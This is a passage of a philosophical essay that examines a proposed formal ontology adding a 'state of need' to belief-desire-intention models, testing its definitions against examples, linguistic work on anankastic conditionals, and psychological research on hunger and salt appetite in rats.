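Biccheri and colleagues don't apply d6 to an example, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose the driver is hungry and tired at nine in the evening, and is in one state of need about₁ eating and another about₁ sleeping.

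1. Eating is a goal of hers only if it is compatible with everything else she desires or needs, which includes sleeping.
2. It is compatible with sleeping only if some possible event is both a case of eating and a case of sleeping.
3. No event is both, so eating is not a goal of hers.
4. By the same reasoning, sleeping is not a goal of hers either.

Yet she could have dinner and then go to bed. Most people in her position would have both goals and see no conflict between them.

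The explanation that accompanies d6 is less strict than the formula. It describes desires or needs as incompatible if they "cannot be simultaneously satisfied". The driver can eat while she listens to the radio, so she could satisfy both at the same time, but through two different events, whereas the formula requires a single event. Even the explanation is too strict for eating and sleeping, which conflict only if she has to do both at once.

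If someone defended the formula by treating her whole evening, including dinner and sleep, as one event that falls under both concepts, then by d1 her need to eat would be about₂ the hours she slept.

The difficulty also affects means and ends. Suppose a traveller desires to visit a museum and needs to catch a bus to get there. No bus ride is a museum visit, so by d6 neither catching the bus nor visiting the museum is a goal of his. This is a serious fault in a theory meant to represent needs as goals people pursue for the sake of other goals.

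An easy repair is to count two contents as compatible if it is possible for one event to fall under the first *and* another event, perhaps later, to fall under the second. The driver and the traveller would then each have both goals.

The definition would still not account for choice. Biccheri gives the example of someone who needs both rest and exercise this morning. He says that she must decide between them, and that the need she selects becomes her goal. But his version of the definition adds only that the competing desire or need must have a different content, and neither version has a symbol for selection. Suppose she decides to go for a run. She still needs rest, so the two needs still conflict, and by the definition running is not her goal even though she has chosen it. The definition also makes an idle wish a goal if it is the person's only wish, even though she has never decided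 to act on it.

Other theories avoid this. Biccheri reports that Cohen and Levesque start with goals the agent has already chosen and require only these to be consistent, so her other desires can conflict. Zuppiroli and colleagues go further and deliberately leave conflicts between intentions out of their axioms. In their ontology, an agent may have incompatible intentions before she commits herself, and the software that reasons about her has to detect the conflict from the context.

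These faults lie in the treatment of goals, and they would remain if one removed needs from d6 and left only desires. So they don't count against states of need. But d6 is also the only place in these axioms where a state of need has any effect, and its effect there is the same as a desire's.

### What the thesis changes

Having dropped absolute needs, Biccheri classes the remaining, instrumental needs as pro-attitudes, along with desires and intentions. Desires can be end goals or instrumental goals, but needs can only be instrumental. He also explicitly assumes that public offices can "watch inside" citizens' minds and read off what they need, which he calls a simplification for modelling. This is a large simplification, because the trouble with public services began with offices misjudging people's needs.

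Unlike the paper, the thesis gives an argument for adding need to BDI. Biccheri proposes that a need arises when, on Bratman's theory, an intention leads to further planning. As soon as the agent has settled on a goal, the need helps keep her plan coherent by limiting what she can do next.

Biccheri's own examples make it doubtful that need adds anything. To explain Bratman's theory, he describes Giovanni (not the one who paid Lucia), who intends to go to Rome on Monday. Giovanni first intends to take the car, then remembers that he has promised it to his sister, so he decides on the train and forms a new intention to buy a ticket. Some pages later, to introduce needs, Biccheri returns to the trip and says that Giovanni needs to take the car to go to Rome. But the first explanation mentions only beliefs and intentions, and it seems complete without that need.

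A defender could reply that there is a stage in between, when Giovanni has decided to go to Rome but has no way of getting there. His need would be this unsolved problem, which prompts him to think about cars and trains. This is probably the best role for a state of need in planning. But Giovanni's intention to go, together with his belief that he hasn't arranged transport, would prompt the same thoughts.

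The thesis is also unclear about whether needs or goals come first. In the section that adds need to BDI, needs are instrumental goals that depend on the agent's end goals. The formal section that follows treats need and desire as primitives and defines goals as needs or desires that the agent has selected. If every need is a goal, there are no unselected needs to choose from. The person who needs both rest and exercise has two needs before she has chosen either, so she fits the formal section better.

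The distinction between needs and desires almost disappears in the formal section. Biccheri defines the weaker of his two kinds of need as an instrumental goal, and he defines one of his two kinds of desire in the same words. Anyone who has that kind of need for something therefore also has that kind of desire for it. Biccheri accepts that the two are similar. In one example Luigi desires to meet Carla in order to talk to her, and in another he needs help to solve some maths problems. In both, there are other ways to reach the end.

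He suggests that the real difference appears when there is no other way to achieve an end. Laura can't live and work permanently in the United States without a Green Card, and he thinks that only a need, never a desire, can play the role of a goal like getting one. But whether there is another way depends on American immigration law. Suppose Congress created a second route to permanent residence, and Laura didn't hear about it. Getting a Green Card would no longer be indispensable, so her state of mind could no longer play the role he reserves for needs, even though it hadn't changed. Whether a means is indispensable or optional matters to Laura, but it doesn't mark a difference between two attitudes.

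### Beliefs, desires and intentions as dispositions

*Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention*, by Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier, appeared in the same proceedings as the proposal for need states and presents a rival ontology. It treats belief, desire and intention as dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as the fragility of a glass, that shows itself when something triggers it.

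Toyoshima and colleagues give the example of John, who is at home on a winter day. He feels cold and desires to get warm. He believes that pushing a button will start the heater, so he forms an intention to push it, and does. He held this belief all summer without thinking about it. They call this standing belief *dispositional*. When he wonders how to get warm, it becomes active as an *occurrent* belief, a mental process of taking something to be the case. Desires can also be dispositional or occurrent, and an occurrent desire is a process of wanting something to be the case.

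They don't define belief as a disposition to act, because John would still believe that the button starts the heater if he were paralysed. A desire can also be active without affecting what a person does, as when John wants to be warm but wants even more to save energy. Intentions, by contrast, are dispositions to act. Each results from a decision process that includes at least one occurrent belief and one occurrent desire. John acts on his intention when he pushes the button.

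This ontology has no state of need, but Toyoshima and colleagues don't argue against having one. They present their three attitudes as a core that may require further categories. Yet their first example is a man who is cold, whom most people would describe as needing to warm up, and they analyse his state using only a feeling and a desire. One topic they leave for later is "instrumental desire", such as Mary's desire to raise her feet because she desires to climb the stairs. Since she can't climb the stairs without raising her feet, raising them is the sort of goal that Biccheri reserves for needs.

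Toyoshima and colleagues offer a way to tell whether two states are the same, which the proposal for need states lacks. They treat two simple dispositions as identical if they have the same physical basis, the same minimal triggers and the same full set of effects. They don't apply this rule to needs, but it would imply that a disposition to need warmth differs from a disposition to desire it if the two have different triggers, lead to different mental processes or have different bases in the brain. For example, a drop in body temperature might trigger the need, while the thought of a warm room might trigger the desire. A sceptic could answer that this is a single desire with two triggers, since Toyoshima and colleagues allow that some dispositions have more than one, but evidence could help to settle that disagreement.

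The dispositional approach can also account for needs that are not in anyone's mind. McLeod compares needs to the solubility of salt, and Paul's need for iron could similarly be his body's disposition to deteriorate when iron runs short. An office could then record the need before Paul knew about it, without attributing to him a mental state he didn't have.

The idea of a separate state of need has had little influence on either this ontology or a later one. Toyoshima and colleagues cite Biccheri and colleagues only for the two kinds of aboutness. In their review of earlier ontologies, Zuppiroli and colleagues credit the dispositional account and an older DOLCE-based ontology of mind that Ferrario co-wrote, but don't mention the proposal for need. In their own ontology, belief, desire and intention are disjoint, as they are for Biccheri and colleagues, but they are things that persist through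 time rather than events.

One of their test cases involves a person whose banking app reports that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. They gave the ontology to a language model, GPT-4o, and had it write out the person's mental states. It listed a belief that Ghadeh has asked for the money, a desire to pay her and an intention to pay her. Many people who received such a request would say "I need to pay Ghadeh", and some of them would not want to. Desire comes closest of the ontology's three attitudes to what moves these people, but it fits them only if "desire" also covers obligations.

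## Do the formal definitions match what people mean by "need"?

Biccheri and colleagues add a state of need, written need₀, to belief, desire and intention. It is one of four notions of need in their ontology. The other three are meant to capture the everyday uses of the word that they began with. For example, a traveller needs a bus, though a train would do, a driver needs a licence, which has no substitute, and people need food because they come to harm without it. If the definitions fit these uses, they should also show how often an ordinary need involves the new attitude, need₀.

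### Means and ends in symbols

Under their definition d6, a person's goals are the things she desires or needs₀ that don't conflict with anything else she desires or needs₀. The next six formulas sort these goals into means and ends. In these formulas, i is the agent, pre(e, t) means that event e is present at time t, and t ≺ t′ means that t is earlier than t′.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
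| d7 | sat(e, y, t) ↔ pre(e, t) ∧ cf(y, e, t) | An event satisfies a content at a time if it is present then and falls under that content. |
| d8 | igoal(i, y, t) ↔ goal(i, y, t) ∧ ∃y′∃t′ [goal(i, y′, t′) ∧ t ≺ t′ ∧ (∃e sat(e, y, t) → ∃e′ sat(e′, y′, t′))] | A goal is instrumental if the agent has some later goal such that, if an event satisfies the earlier one, an event satisfies the later one. |
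| d9 | egoal(i, y, t) ↔ goal(i, y, t) ∧ ¬igoal(i, y, t) | An end goal is any goal that is not instrumental. |
| d10 | need₁(i, y, t) ↔ igoal(i, y, t) | To need₁ something is to have it as an instrumental goal. |
| d11 | need₂(i, y, t) ↔ igoal(i, y, t) ∧ ∃y′∃t′ [goal(i, y′, t′) ∧ t ≺ t′ ∧ (∃e sat(e, y, t) ↔ ∃e′ sat(e′, y′, t′))] | To need₂ something is to have it as an instrumental goal that is both necessary and sufficient for a later goal. |
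| d12 | need₃(i, y, t) → egoal(i, y, t) ∧ need₀(i, y, t) | Anyone who needs₃ something has it as an end goal and is in a state of need about it. |

The bus is supposed to be an example of need₁, the licence of need₂ and food of need₃. The formulas for the bus (d8) and the licence (d11) differ in one arrow. In d8 the arrow runs from the means to the end, so the means has to be sufficient, while in d11 it runs both ways, so the means has to be necessary as well.

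Harm is missing from d12, although harm was what distinguished the need for food from the other two uses. The arrow in d12 also runs only one way, so an office can use it to work out what follows if a baby needs₃ food, but not to establish that she does.

Under d7, an event can satisfy a goal only if it is present when the agent has the goal. If a man's goal at noon is to eat supper at eight, nothing present at noon can satisfy it. Biccheri and colleagues notice this and suggest building the time into the concept, so that his goal is about eating supper *at eight*, but leave the details for later work.

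Another problem is that d6, as written, prevents a traveller from having both a bus ride and a museum visit as goals. The tests below use a simple fix, which treats two goals as compatible if different events could satisfy them.

### Maria's allowance

Biccheri and colleagues illustrate the definitions with another single mother called Maria, who has a low income and has just had a baby. Her end goal is probably the child's well-being, which requires food, clothes and nappies, and having enough money to pay for them is an instrumental goal. If the office that looks at her finances concludes that extra income is the only way she can afford these things, she needs₂ the income, and the office pays her a single parent's allowance. A different office might also deliver food to her home and lend her clothes and nappies, and each of these services would meet a need₁. The baby's own needs for food,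 personal autonomy and freedom are cases of need₃.

Biccheri adds two examples in his thesis. In the first, John has been hurt in a car accident and wants to recover quickly. Either rehabilitation in hospital or care in a nursing home would achieve this, so he needs₁ whichever the office provides. In the second, John is about to retire and wants to be able to support himself in old age. The office assumes that, given its means, only a monthly income will achieve this, so he needs₂ a pension.

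In all three examples, the kind of need depends on what the office offers. If Maria's town opened a nappy-lending scheme, she might go from needing₂ the money to needing₁ it, without any change in her state of mind. This is sensible for planning services, because an office should know which of its services people could manage without. But it means that need₁ and need₂ classify people's situations, which can differ even when their states of mind are the same.

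The definitions also require Maria to have the money as a goal already, which she almost certainly does. Another new mother may not have realised that her savings will run out in March, in which case she neither needs₁ nor needs₂ extra income. Yet she is the sort of person Biccheri and colleagues want to reach with *proactive* services, which an office offers before anyone asks.

### Needing something without a state of need

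Biccheri and colleagues point out that neither need₁ nor need₂ implies need₀, because both are instrumental goals, and an instrumental goal may come from a desire. Suppose a teenager is eager to drive and desires a licence so that she can. If the licence is an instrumental goal of hers, then by d10 she needs₁ it, even though she doesn't have the attitude of needing towards anything.

Most of the needs that people mention in a day are for something as a means, such as change for the meter, a signature or a lift to the station. By these definitions, a person can have all of them without ever being in a state of need. Only need₃ guarantees that state, and need₃ covers food and freedom, where a mental state is hardest to find. Paul, for example, needed iron before he had any thought of it.

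The thesis widens the gap. Biccheri decides that absolute needs aren't attitudes, so he removes need₃ but leaves the definitions of need₁ and need₂ unchanged. As a result, neither remaining kind of need requires anyone to be in a state of need, whereas one of his two kinds of desire, the desire for something as an end, does require a state of desire. The formula also doesn't capture his claim that only a need, never a desire, can play the role of Laura's Green Card. Laura would meet the definition of need₂ equally well if she merely desired the card.

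Biccheri and colleagues might not mind, since they present need₀ as a separate use of the word and don't claim that the other uses have it in common. But they introduced the attitude with a citizen who needs a child benefit, and whose "mental state of need" is directed at the concept of the office providing one. A child benefit is a means to looking after a child, so they treat the same need as a mental state when they explain what needs are about, and as a goal that may involve no such state when they define the kinds of need.

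Biccheri closes the gap elsewhere in the thesis, in a version of the ontology built with Protégé, an ontology editor. There he classifies both kinds of instrumental need as subtypes of the state of need, which in effect adds need₀ to d10 and d11.

The addition creates a problem. Suppose the teenager has a brother who dreads the driving test but has to drive for his job. He may well be in whatever state Biccheri has in mind, since he thinks he can't do without the licence and takes no pleasure in the prospect of getting it. His sister only desires it. Under the amended definitions, he needs a licence and she doesn't, even though the law requires both of them to have one to drive.

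Someone could reply that she is in a state of need too, because she knows she can't drive lawfully without a licence. But if knowing this is enough, a person is in a state of need whenever they have a goal and a belief about what it requires. A sceptic would use the same goal and belief to explain needs without a new attitude.

### The licence is not enough

A licence is necessary for driving lawfully but doesn't provide a car. That already made it a poor satisfier in the 2019 model, and the consequences are odder in the later definitions. Biccheri and colleagues don't work through this case, so the following steps are mine. I read the arrow in d8 as they explain it in words, so that an instrumental goal is one whose satisfier brings about the end. The teenager has no car, and her goals are to get a licence this month and to drive to the coast next month.

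1. Getting the licence will not bring about the drive to the coast, so by d8 it is not an instrumental goal with respect to that drive.
2. If it doesn't bring about any other later goal of hers, it is not an instrumental goal at all. By d10 and d11, she neither needs₁ nor needs₂ it.
3. It is still a goal. By d9 it is therefore an end goal, something she pursues for its own sake.

The standard example of need₂ is now grouped with food and freedom. The allowance has the same problem, since the money does not help the baby until Maria spends it.

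Some of the wording suggests that sufficiency was never part of the idea. When Biccheri and colleagues first list the uses of "need", they describe the licence as necessary "besides sufficient". When they repeat the list a few pages later, they describe the licence only as something without which the end can't be achieved. The introduction to the thesis also describes this use as necessity alone, but the formula in the thesis still has the two-way arrow.

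One defence is that the licence is sufficient once everything else is in place. If the teenager had a car, a full tank and a free weekend, the licence would be the only thing missing. This works for people who are missing one thing. But a girl with neither licence nor car would say she needs both, while on this defence she would need₂ neither, because neither on its own would get her to the coast.

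The licence would be sufficient if all the other requirements were met, but so would the car, the petrol and any other necessary condition that completes a sufficient set. If the defence relies on this conditional sense of sufficiency, the sufficiency requirement no longer rules anything out, and it would be simpler to define need₂ by necessity.

### Goals that go unmet

So far the arrow in d8 has had the meaning that Biccheri and colleagues give it in prose. In the formula, however, it is the material conditional of ordinary logic, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The whole conditional is therefore true whenever the first half is false.

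The implications depend on whether the formula covers only actual events or possible ones too. Biccheri and colleagues describe a satisfier as an existing event, which suggests only actual ones, but a note to the same definition says that DOLCE's domain includes possible events. They don't derive the results below on either reading.

We can start with actual events. Suppose Maria's baby is hungry at noon, nobody feeds her, and in the evening she wants to be held. We will assume that being fed and being held are both goals of the baby's.

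1. No event at noon satisfies the content "this baby being fed".
2. So the conditional "if an event satisfies her goal of being fed at noon, an event satisfies her goal of being held in the evening" is true, because its first half is false.
3. Being held is a later goal. By d8, being fed at noon is therefore an instrumental goal.
4. By d9 it is not an end goal, and by d12 she doesn't need₃ to be fed.

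Any later goal would have had the same effect, including the goal of being fed at six. An unmet basic need therefore can't be a need₃ if the person later has some other goal. This makes the definition useless for the people an office most wants to find. If a clerk recorded that the baby needs₃ food, that nobody fed her at noon, and that she wanted something in the evening, the file would contradict the axioms.

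Even if somebody feeds the baby at noon, which makes the first half of the conditional true, being fed is an end goal only if the second half is false for every later goal. She would then need₃ her milk at noon only if no event ever satisfied any of her later goals while she had that goal.

The definition of need₂ has the opposite fault and counts too much as a need. It uses a two-way arrow, which is true whenever both halves are true or both are false. If a driver wants a coffee at noon and wants to be home at six, then she needed₂ the coffee in order to be home at six if she got both things or neither.

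If the definitions cover possible events, the results are different but no better. "Some event satisfies her goal of being home at six" is then true as long as such an event is possible. DOLCE admits a concept only if something falls under it in at least one possible world, so nearly every goal is satisfied by some possible event, and both halves of the conditional are nearly always true. If a person has later goals, almost any goal of hers therefore counts as both need₁ and need₂, and hardly any end goals are left.

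The obvious repair is to strengthen the conditional. DOLCE already includes a logic of necessity, so one could require the end to follow *necessarily* from the means. "Necessarily" would have to mean something like "in every realistic future in which the rest of the plan goes as expected", because there are possible worlds in which the traveller catches his bus and the museum has burned down. The driver's coffee is then no longer a means to being home at six, since she could easily drink it and then sit in traffic. The baby could be fed at noon and not held in the evening, so being fed can be an end goal again, whether or not anybody feeds her.

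Two kinds of case still satisfy the formal definition when they shouldn't. A fisherman wants the tide to be in at six, and it will be whatever he does, so everything he wants this morning counts as sufficient for the tide. A farmer who wants rain may also want to see his barometer fall, because rain has always followed a fall. The fall is a sign of rain and not a means to it, but it also counts as sufficient, because rain follows in every realistic future where the barometer falls.

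A causal conditional handles both cases, because breakfast doesn't cause the tide and barometers don't cause rain. It is also closest to the phrase "brings about". Biccheri and colleagues would have to add a causal relation to their axioms, because the printed ones don't include it. The licence is a more serious difficulty. It makes driving lawful but doesn't cause anyone to drive, so a purely causal definition would always exclude it.

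Neither repair helps with things that people need in two ways at once. A runner needs water because she will come to harm without it. If a drink now is also all she requires to finish her race, it is an instrumental goal under d8. It then can't also be an end goal under d9, so she no longer needs₃ it. McLeod says the opposite, that the original need remains in such cases when a further goal is added. The remedy is to give up d9 and let one goal be both a means and an end.

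### A newborn's freedom

Even if the definitions of means and ends were in order, the baby's need for freedom would still be a problem, because d12 makes it depend on her having a state of need. By d5, she takes part in this state, and it is about₁ the concept of freedom. By d9, freedom must also be one of her goals.

The axioms don't allow the office, or Maria, to have the attitude on the baby's behalf, because each state of need belongs to a single agent. If Maria is in a state of need about her daughter's freedom, then it is Maria who needs₀ it.

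A better reply is that the axioms only connect a state with a concept, and don't require the person in the state to understand the concept. Hunger gives this some support, because a newborn searches for the breast and settles when she is fed, which is a reason to connect her state with food even though she has no word for it. But a child born into slavery needs freedom, and nothing she does as a newborn connects any state of hers with freedom in the same way. She may struggle when somebody wraps her too tightly, but that state is about being able to move her arms, and a looser blanket would satisfy it.

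The formula would fit both needs if it dropped the mental state and restored the condition about harm, as in Wiggins's definition of absolute need. That definition applies to the newborn, and to Paul before his blood test, because it doesn't depend on their mental states.

### "If you want to go to Harlem"

Linguists have studied needs of the form "A needs X for P" for decades, mostly through sentences such as "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train". The example goes back to Sæbø's *Necessary Conditions in a Natural Language*. Linguists call these sentences anankastic conditionals. The term comes from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1963 called a statement anankastic if it makes one thing a necessary condition of another.

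According to Sæbø's *Anankastic conditionals*, the hallmark of these conditionals is that the goal in the if-clause can't be reached unless the main clause comes true. "The zebra has to outrun the lion if it wants to survive" amounts to "The zebra won't survive if it doesn't outrun the lion". The verb may be "must", "have to" or "need", as in "My father needs a magnifier if he wants to read anything". This means that he can't read without one. That can be true whatever he thinks about magnifiers, even if he insists that his eyes are fine.

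The paraphrase about the zebra leaves out the word "want", and putting it back changes the meaning: "The zebra can't want to survive if it doesn't outrun the lion." But other sentences of the same form are about wanting. The philosopher R. M. Hare noticed this contrast, and Cariani, in *Default Premise Semantics*, illustrates it with the desire to put sugar in one's soup. A friend could tell someone with this desire that in that case he has to use a spoon, or that in that case he has to see a doctor, where only the advice to see a doctor is about the desire itself.

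If someone wants to put sugar in their soup, the desire itself is the reason for seeing a doctor, because it is a strange thing to want. A spoon is necessary only for getting the sugar into the soup, so someone who did it for a bet, without having the desire, would need one just as much.

Explaining how "want" drops out has proved hard. On Angelika Kratzer's theory, "You have to take the A train" is true if you take it in all the best possibilities, meaning those compatible with the facts that come closest to fulfilling your desires. An if-clause narrows the possibilities. Chen and Hacquard, in *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals*, consider a listener who actually wants to go to Hoboken, which only the PATH train serves. The clause "if you want to go to Harlem" selects possibilities in which he wants to go to Harlem, but the theory still ranks them by his actual desires, so he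 takes the PATH train in the best of them. The theory therefore makes the sentence false, though the A train is the only way to Harlem and speakers judge the sentence true. Adding Harlem to his desires isn't enough, because he presumably still wants to go to Hoboken too, and the best possibilities then include trips to each.

Some linguists have therefore proposed that the sentence contains a silent purpose clause, "to go to Harlem". Others give "want" a special sense, meaning a desire that outranks all others. Chen and Hacquard think both proposals miss how general the pattern is, since it also occurs with laws. "If the law mandates that street cleaning is on Thursdays, Al must move her car" can convey that Al must move it if the cleaning is on Thursdays. They suggest instead that listeners infer from "you want to go to Harlem" that, as far as your desires are concerned, you must go there.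 Listeners then consider only possibilities in which you go, and in all of those you take the A train. If the sentence begins "If *Mary* wants you to go to Harlem", the inference fails because Mary is no authority on your desires, and the reading disappears.

Researchers still disagree about how the sentence gets its meaning from its parts. Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery*, calls this problem an enigma, and Sæbø also finds no consensus. But researchers broadly agree that the sentence means that taking the A train is necessary for getting to Harlem. None of the rival explanations uses an attitude of needing. The only attitude in them is wanting, which introduces the goal.

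Something can be necessary for an end even if nobody wants that end. Another of Sæbø's examples, "Insulin is necessary if glucose is to be absorbed by the cells", would be true even if nobody had ever thought about glucose. He also quotes a writer who explains that tax fraud takes work because "you have to do really bad things like keep two sets of books". The context makes clear that the end is tax fraud, but neither the writer nor the reader has to be planning it.

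### Turning the arrow round

This analysis explains why the formal definitions had so much trouble with the licence. In d8, the arrow runs from the means to the end: if she gets it, she reaches her goal. In an anankastic conditional it runs from the end to the means: if she reaches her goal, she has got it. As a definition, with □ for "in every realistic future":

> A needs X for P if and only if □(P → X)

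English expresses what d8 expresses with "can", not "need". As Sæbø observes, "If you want to go to Harlem, you *can* take the A train" normally conveys that the A train will get you there, perhaps as one option among several. A traveller who has a choice of bus, train or shuttle can take the bus but doesn't need to.

The sentence that led Biccheri and colleagues to introduce need₁, "I need to do x, y or z", is also a statement of necessity. In every realistic future in which the traveller gets to town, he takes the bus, the train or the shuttle. Taking one of the three is therefore necessary, though no particular one is. In the same sense, John needs hospital care *or* a place in a nursing home after his accident. A single relation of necessity therefore covers both the bus and the licence, and the two cases differ in how broadly the speaker describes what is needed.

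The reversed arrow also gives the right answer in other cases where the definitions failed. It implies that the girl with neither licence nor car needs both. It also implies that the new mother who doesn't know her money will run out needs extra income if her child is to be well fed, even though she hasn't made it a goal.

The definition □(P → X) isn't a complete theory of needing. If P can't happen in any realistic future, the formula is true of every X, so a man who wants to be in two places at once needs everything. The definition also counts by-products as needs. In every future in which the driver reaches home, her tyres have worn down a little, but she doesn't need them to wear. A complete definition would have to say that X helps P happen or removes an obstacle to it, and that is about as difficult as saying what "brings about" means in d8.

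Defenders of a need state can also fairly object that linguists study sentences, and an attitude might exist even if no common sentence reports it. Biccheri doubts that the behaviour of verbs can show which states are mental. But Biccheri and colleagues offer their definitions as an account of how people use the word "need", so it is fair to compare those definitions with what linguists have found.

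"I need a cigarette" can be false even if the smoker has described his state of mind accurately. The sentence looks like the best candidate for one that reports a distinct attitude of needing, since he names no goal and plainly has a craving. But suppose a friend answers, "You don't need a cigarette, a nicotine patch will do." She is pointing out another way to relieve the craving, not denying that he has it, just as she might tell someone at the airport that he doesn't need a taxi because there is a bus. If the patch works, she was right that he didn't need a cigarette.

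## Do psychology and neuroscience separate needing from wanting?

Even if the smoker didn't need a cigarette, something in him was pushing him towards one. Biccheri and colleagues left cognitive science to discover how a state of need differs from a state of desire. Perhaps needing directs behaviour in its own way, which would make it a good candidate for a separate attitude. But it could also be a condition of the body that changes what a creature desires, or one kind of desire.

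Hunger is a good place to start, because people usually notice it and it makes them do something specific.

### Why a hungry person wants food and not a pill

In 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described thirst as an unpleasant dryness in the throat, together with the thought that a cold drink would relieve it and feel good. On his account, he drinks because he sees the coming pleasure as a reason to drink, and the dryness doesn't move him by itself. If hunger works the same way, the driver has an uncomfortable stomach and thinks a meal would make her feel better. That belief and an ordinary desire for comfort then explain why she stops at the service station.

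This account seems to require too much thought. Dogs get hungry and look for food, and few people would say that a dog first considers reasons to eat. People may differ from dogs, but it would be strange if hunger alone could move a dog but had no effect on a person until she thought about reasons.

It also makes eating seem too similar to taking a painkiller. Someone with a headache wants the pain to stop, and a nap will do as well as a pill if it works as quickly. But a hungry person normally wants to eat, not just to stop feeling hungry. If the driver wanted to eat only to end the discomfort in her stomach, she would be just as happy with an appetite suppressant. People do sometimes treat hunger this way, for example when they are busy, feel light-headed and eat a biscuit so that they can carry on.

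Scanlon's account also does not explain urgency well. An empty stomach is usually much less unpleasant than intense pain, yet a hungry person may be unable to think about anything except food.

Scanlon considered the suggestion that thirst includes an urge to drink, but he thought a mere urge falls short of a desire, because desiring a drink involves seeing drinking as desirable. He may be right about the word "desire", but urges can move people whether or not they count as desires. If they don't, hunger and thirst would motivate people without being beliefs, desires or intentions, which is what a defender of need states wants to show.

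The philosopher Jesse Prinz describes hunger as an unpleasant representation of undernourishment, coupled with an impulse to eat. The coupling is neurological. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region, causes eating, and damage to it stops eating. This explains why the impulse is to eat, but it makes the connection between the impulse and the unpleasant feeling look like an accident of how the brain is wired, whereas a hungry person seems to have a single experience that includes both.

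Attention may provide the missing connection, as it seems to in pain. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel the sensation of being hurt but don't mind it, and they easily ignore it. Doctors have also described a patient with the reverse problem, who felt something unpleasant but couldn't say exactly where it was, how strong it was or what it was like. So the unpleasantness of a pain seems to hold a person's attention, while the sensation determines what the attention is on. That would explain why a man who burns his hand protects the hand instead of looking for any way at all to stop suffering. In hunger, similarly, the unpleasantness would keep the driver's attention on the bodily signs of a lack of food, and her urge would be to put that lack right. (Castelfranchi's account of felt need relies on a belief about what is missing instead.)

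The comparison with pain doesn't fully explain the urge to eat, though. A burning sensation in the hand shows where the trouble is, and protecting the hand is an obvious response, but a hollow sensation in the stomach doesn't show that the remedy is food. A newborn searches for the breast before she has had a chance to learn this. Something besides attention has to connect the sensation with eating, perhaps Prinz's wiring at first and experience later.

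Hunger also makes food attractive. The driver's urge to get rid of her discomfort and her appetite for a pie strengthen each other, but she can satisfy one without the other. If the service station has only dry sandwiches, she may leave full but disappointed. After an excellent but small dinner, she might be delighted and still slightly hungry. She can also give up on the pie, whereas her hunger gets worse if she goes without food.

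These cases show that hunger is not the same as appetite, but they don't show that it isn't a desire. The urge to eat is directed at something, moves the person who has it, and can be outweighed by other things she wants. That is enough to make it a desire in the broad sense that most BDI theories use, so hunger is best described there as a desire with an unpleasant feeling and a cause in the body. Scanlon's narrower sense of desire would allow for another motivating state, but that state would be an urge, and a craving for nicotine is an urge too. The philosophy of hunger therefore gives some support to a separate attitude of *urging*, but not to one that distinguishes what people need from what they crave.

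### Rats that had never been short of salt

Psychologists once thought that deprivation itself drives behaviour. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes a later approach that gives more importance to cues. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward, such as the smell of bread, takes on some of the reward's power to attract. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that this attraction depends on the state of the body, so the smell is far more tempting to a hungry person. The pleasure of the reward also depends on the state of the body. Warmth is more pleasant to someone cold, and seawater, which normally tastes nasty, tastes good to an animal short of sodium.

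Berridge and others use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean the pull that such cues exert. This is narrower than ordinary wanting, since the driver can want to be home by six without any cue to remind her of home.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new bodily need could change this pull at once, without further learning. They fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, followed by a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a sugar solution, and no liquid followed a third lever. The liquids arrived regardless of what the rats did. After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever,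 sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats injections that produced the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in this state before, so they could not have learned that salt tastes good in it. The next day, the levers appeared again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any previous day. The sugar lever became no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third lever.

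Later that day, the rats received the strong salt solution again. The tongue movements that rats make for pleasant tastes were forty times as frequent as on any earlier day, and the rats showed less than half as much disgust. That night they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

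If the lever's pull came only from past experience, the rats would have had to taste the salt again before the lever could attract them. Robinson and Berridge explain why they didn't with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, it is:

> pull of the cue now = learned value of the reward + log κ + γ × value of what comes later

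Here κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the body and brain, and γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later events. If the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. When the rat becomes short of sodium, κ grows. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring later events, that the learned value is −2 and log κ becomes 5. The lever's pull then goes from −2 to 3 at once, without any new learning.

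In this formula, the need is only a number, κ, that changes how much a memory is worth. The rat still has to remember that the lever signals salt. The change in κ also has to be specific to salt, because a general increase would have made the sugar lever more attractive too.

The salt experiment supports the view that need is a bodily state that modulates desire. It comes close to the evidence required to show that need is a separate attitude, because the same rats, with the same training, behaved differently when their need changed. But their desires changed as well. The salt lever repelled them on one day and attracted them two days later, and this attraction explains why they nibbled it.

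A defender could reply that something in the depleted rats must already have been directed at salt, or their responses to the sugar and salt levers would not have changed. That is true, but it may have been only a readiness to respond to salt. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, the salt lever and sodium deficiency together raised Fos 1,700% above its normal level. Sodium deficiency without the lever produced smaller increases, in fewer regions.

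*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar pattern in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that "wanting" depends on. When rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, these neurons became less active than at rest. After sodium depletion, salt made them more active than sugar had. But depletion alone doesn't seem to change their resting activity, so the need appears to change how the rat responds to salt without starting the response by itself.

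The effect of the need on deliberate action is less clear. In some earlier experiments, rats that were newly short of sodium did not act to get salt until they had tasted it while depleted. Robinson and Berridge suggest that these rats relied on memories of how good the results of their actions had been. If needing salt gave a rat an attitude it could use in choosing what to do, it should not have had to taste the salt first. But in other experiments, sodium depletion made rats immediately press a lever paired with salt.

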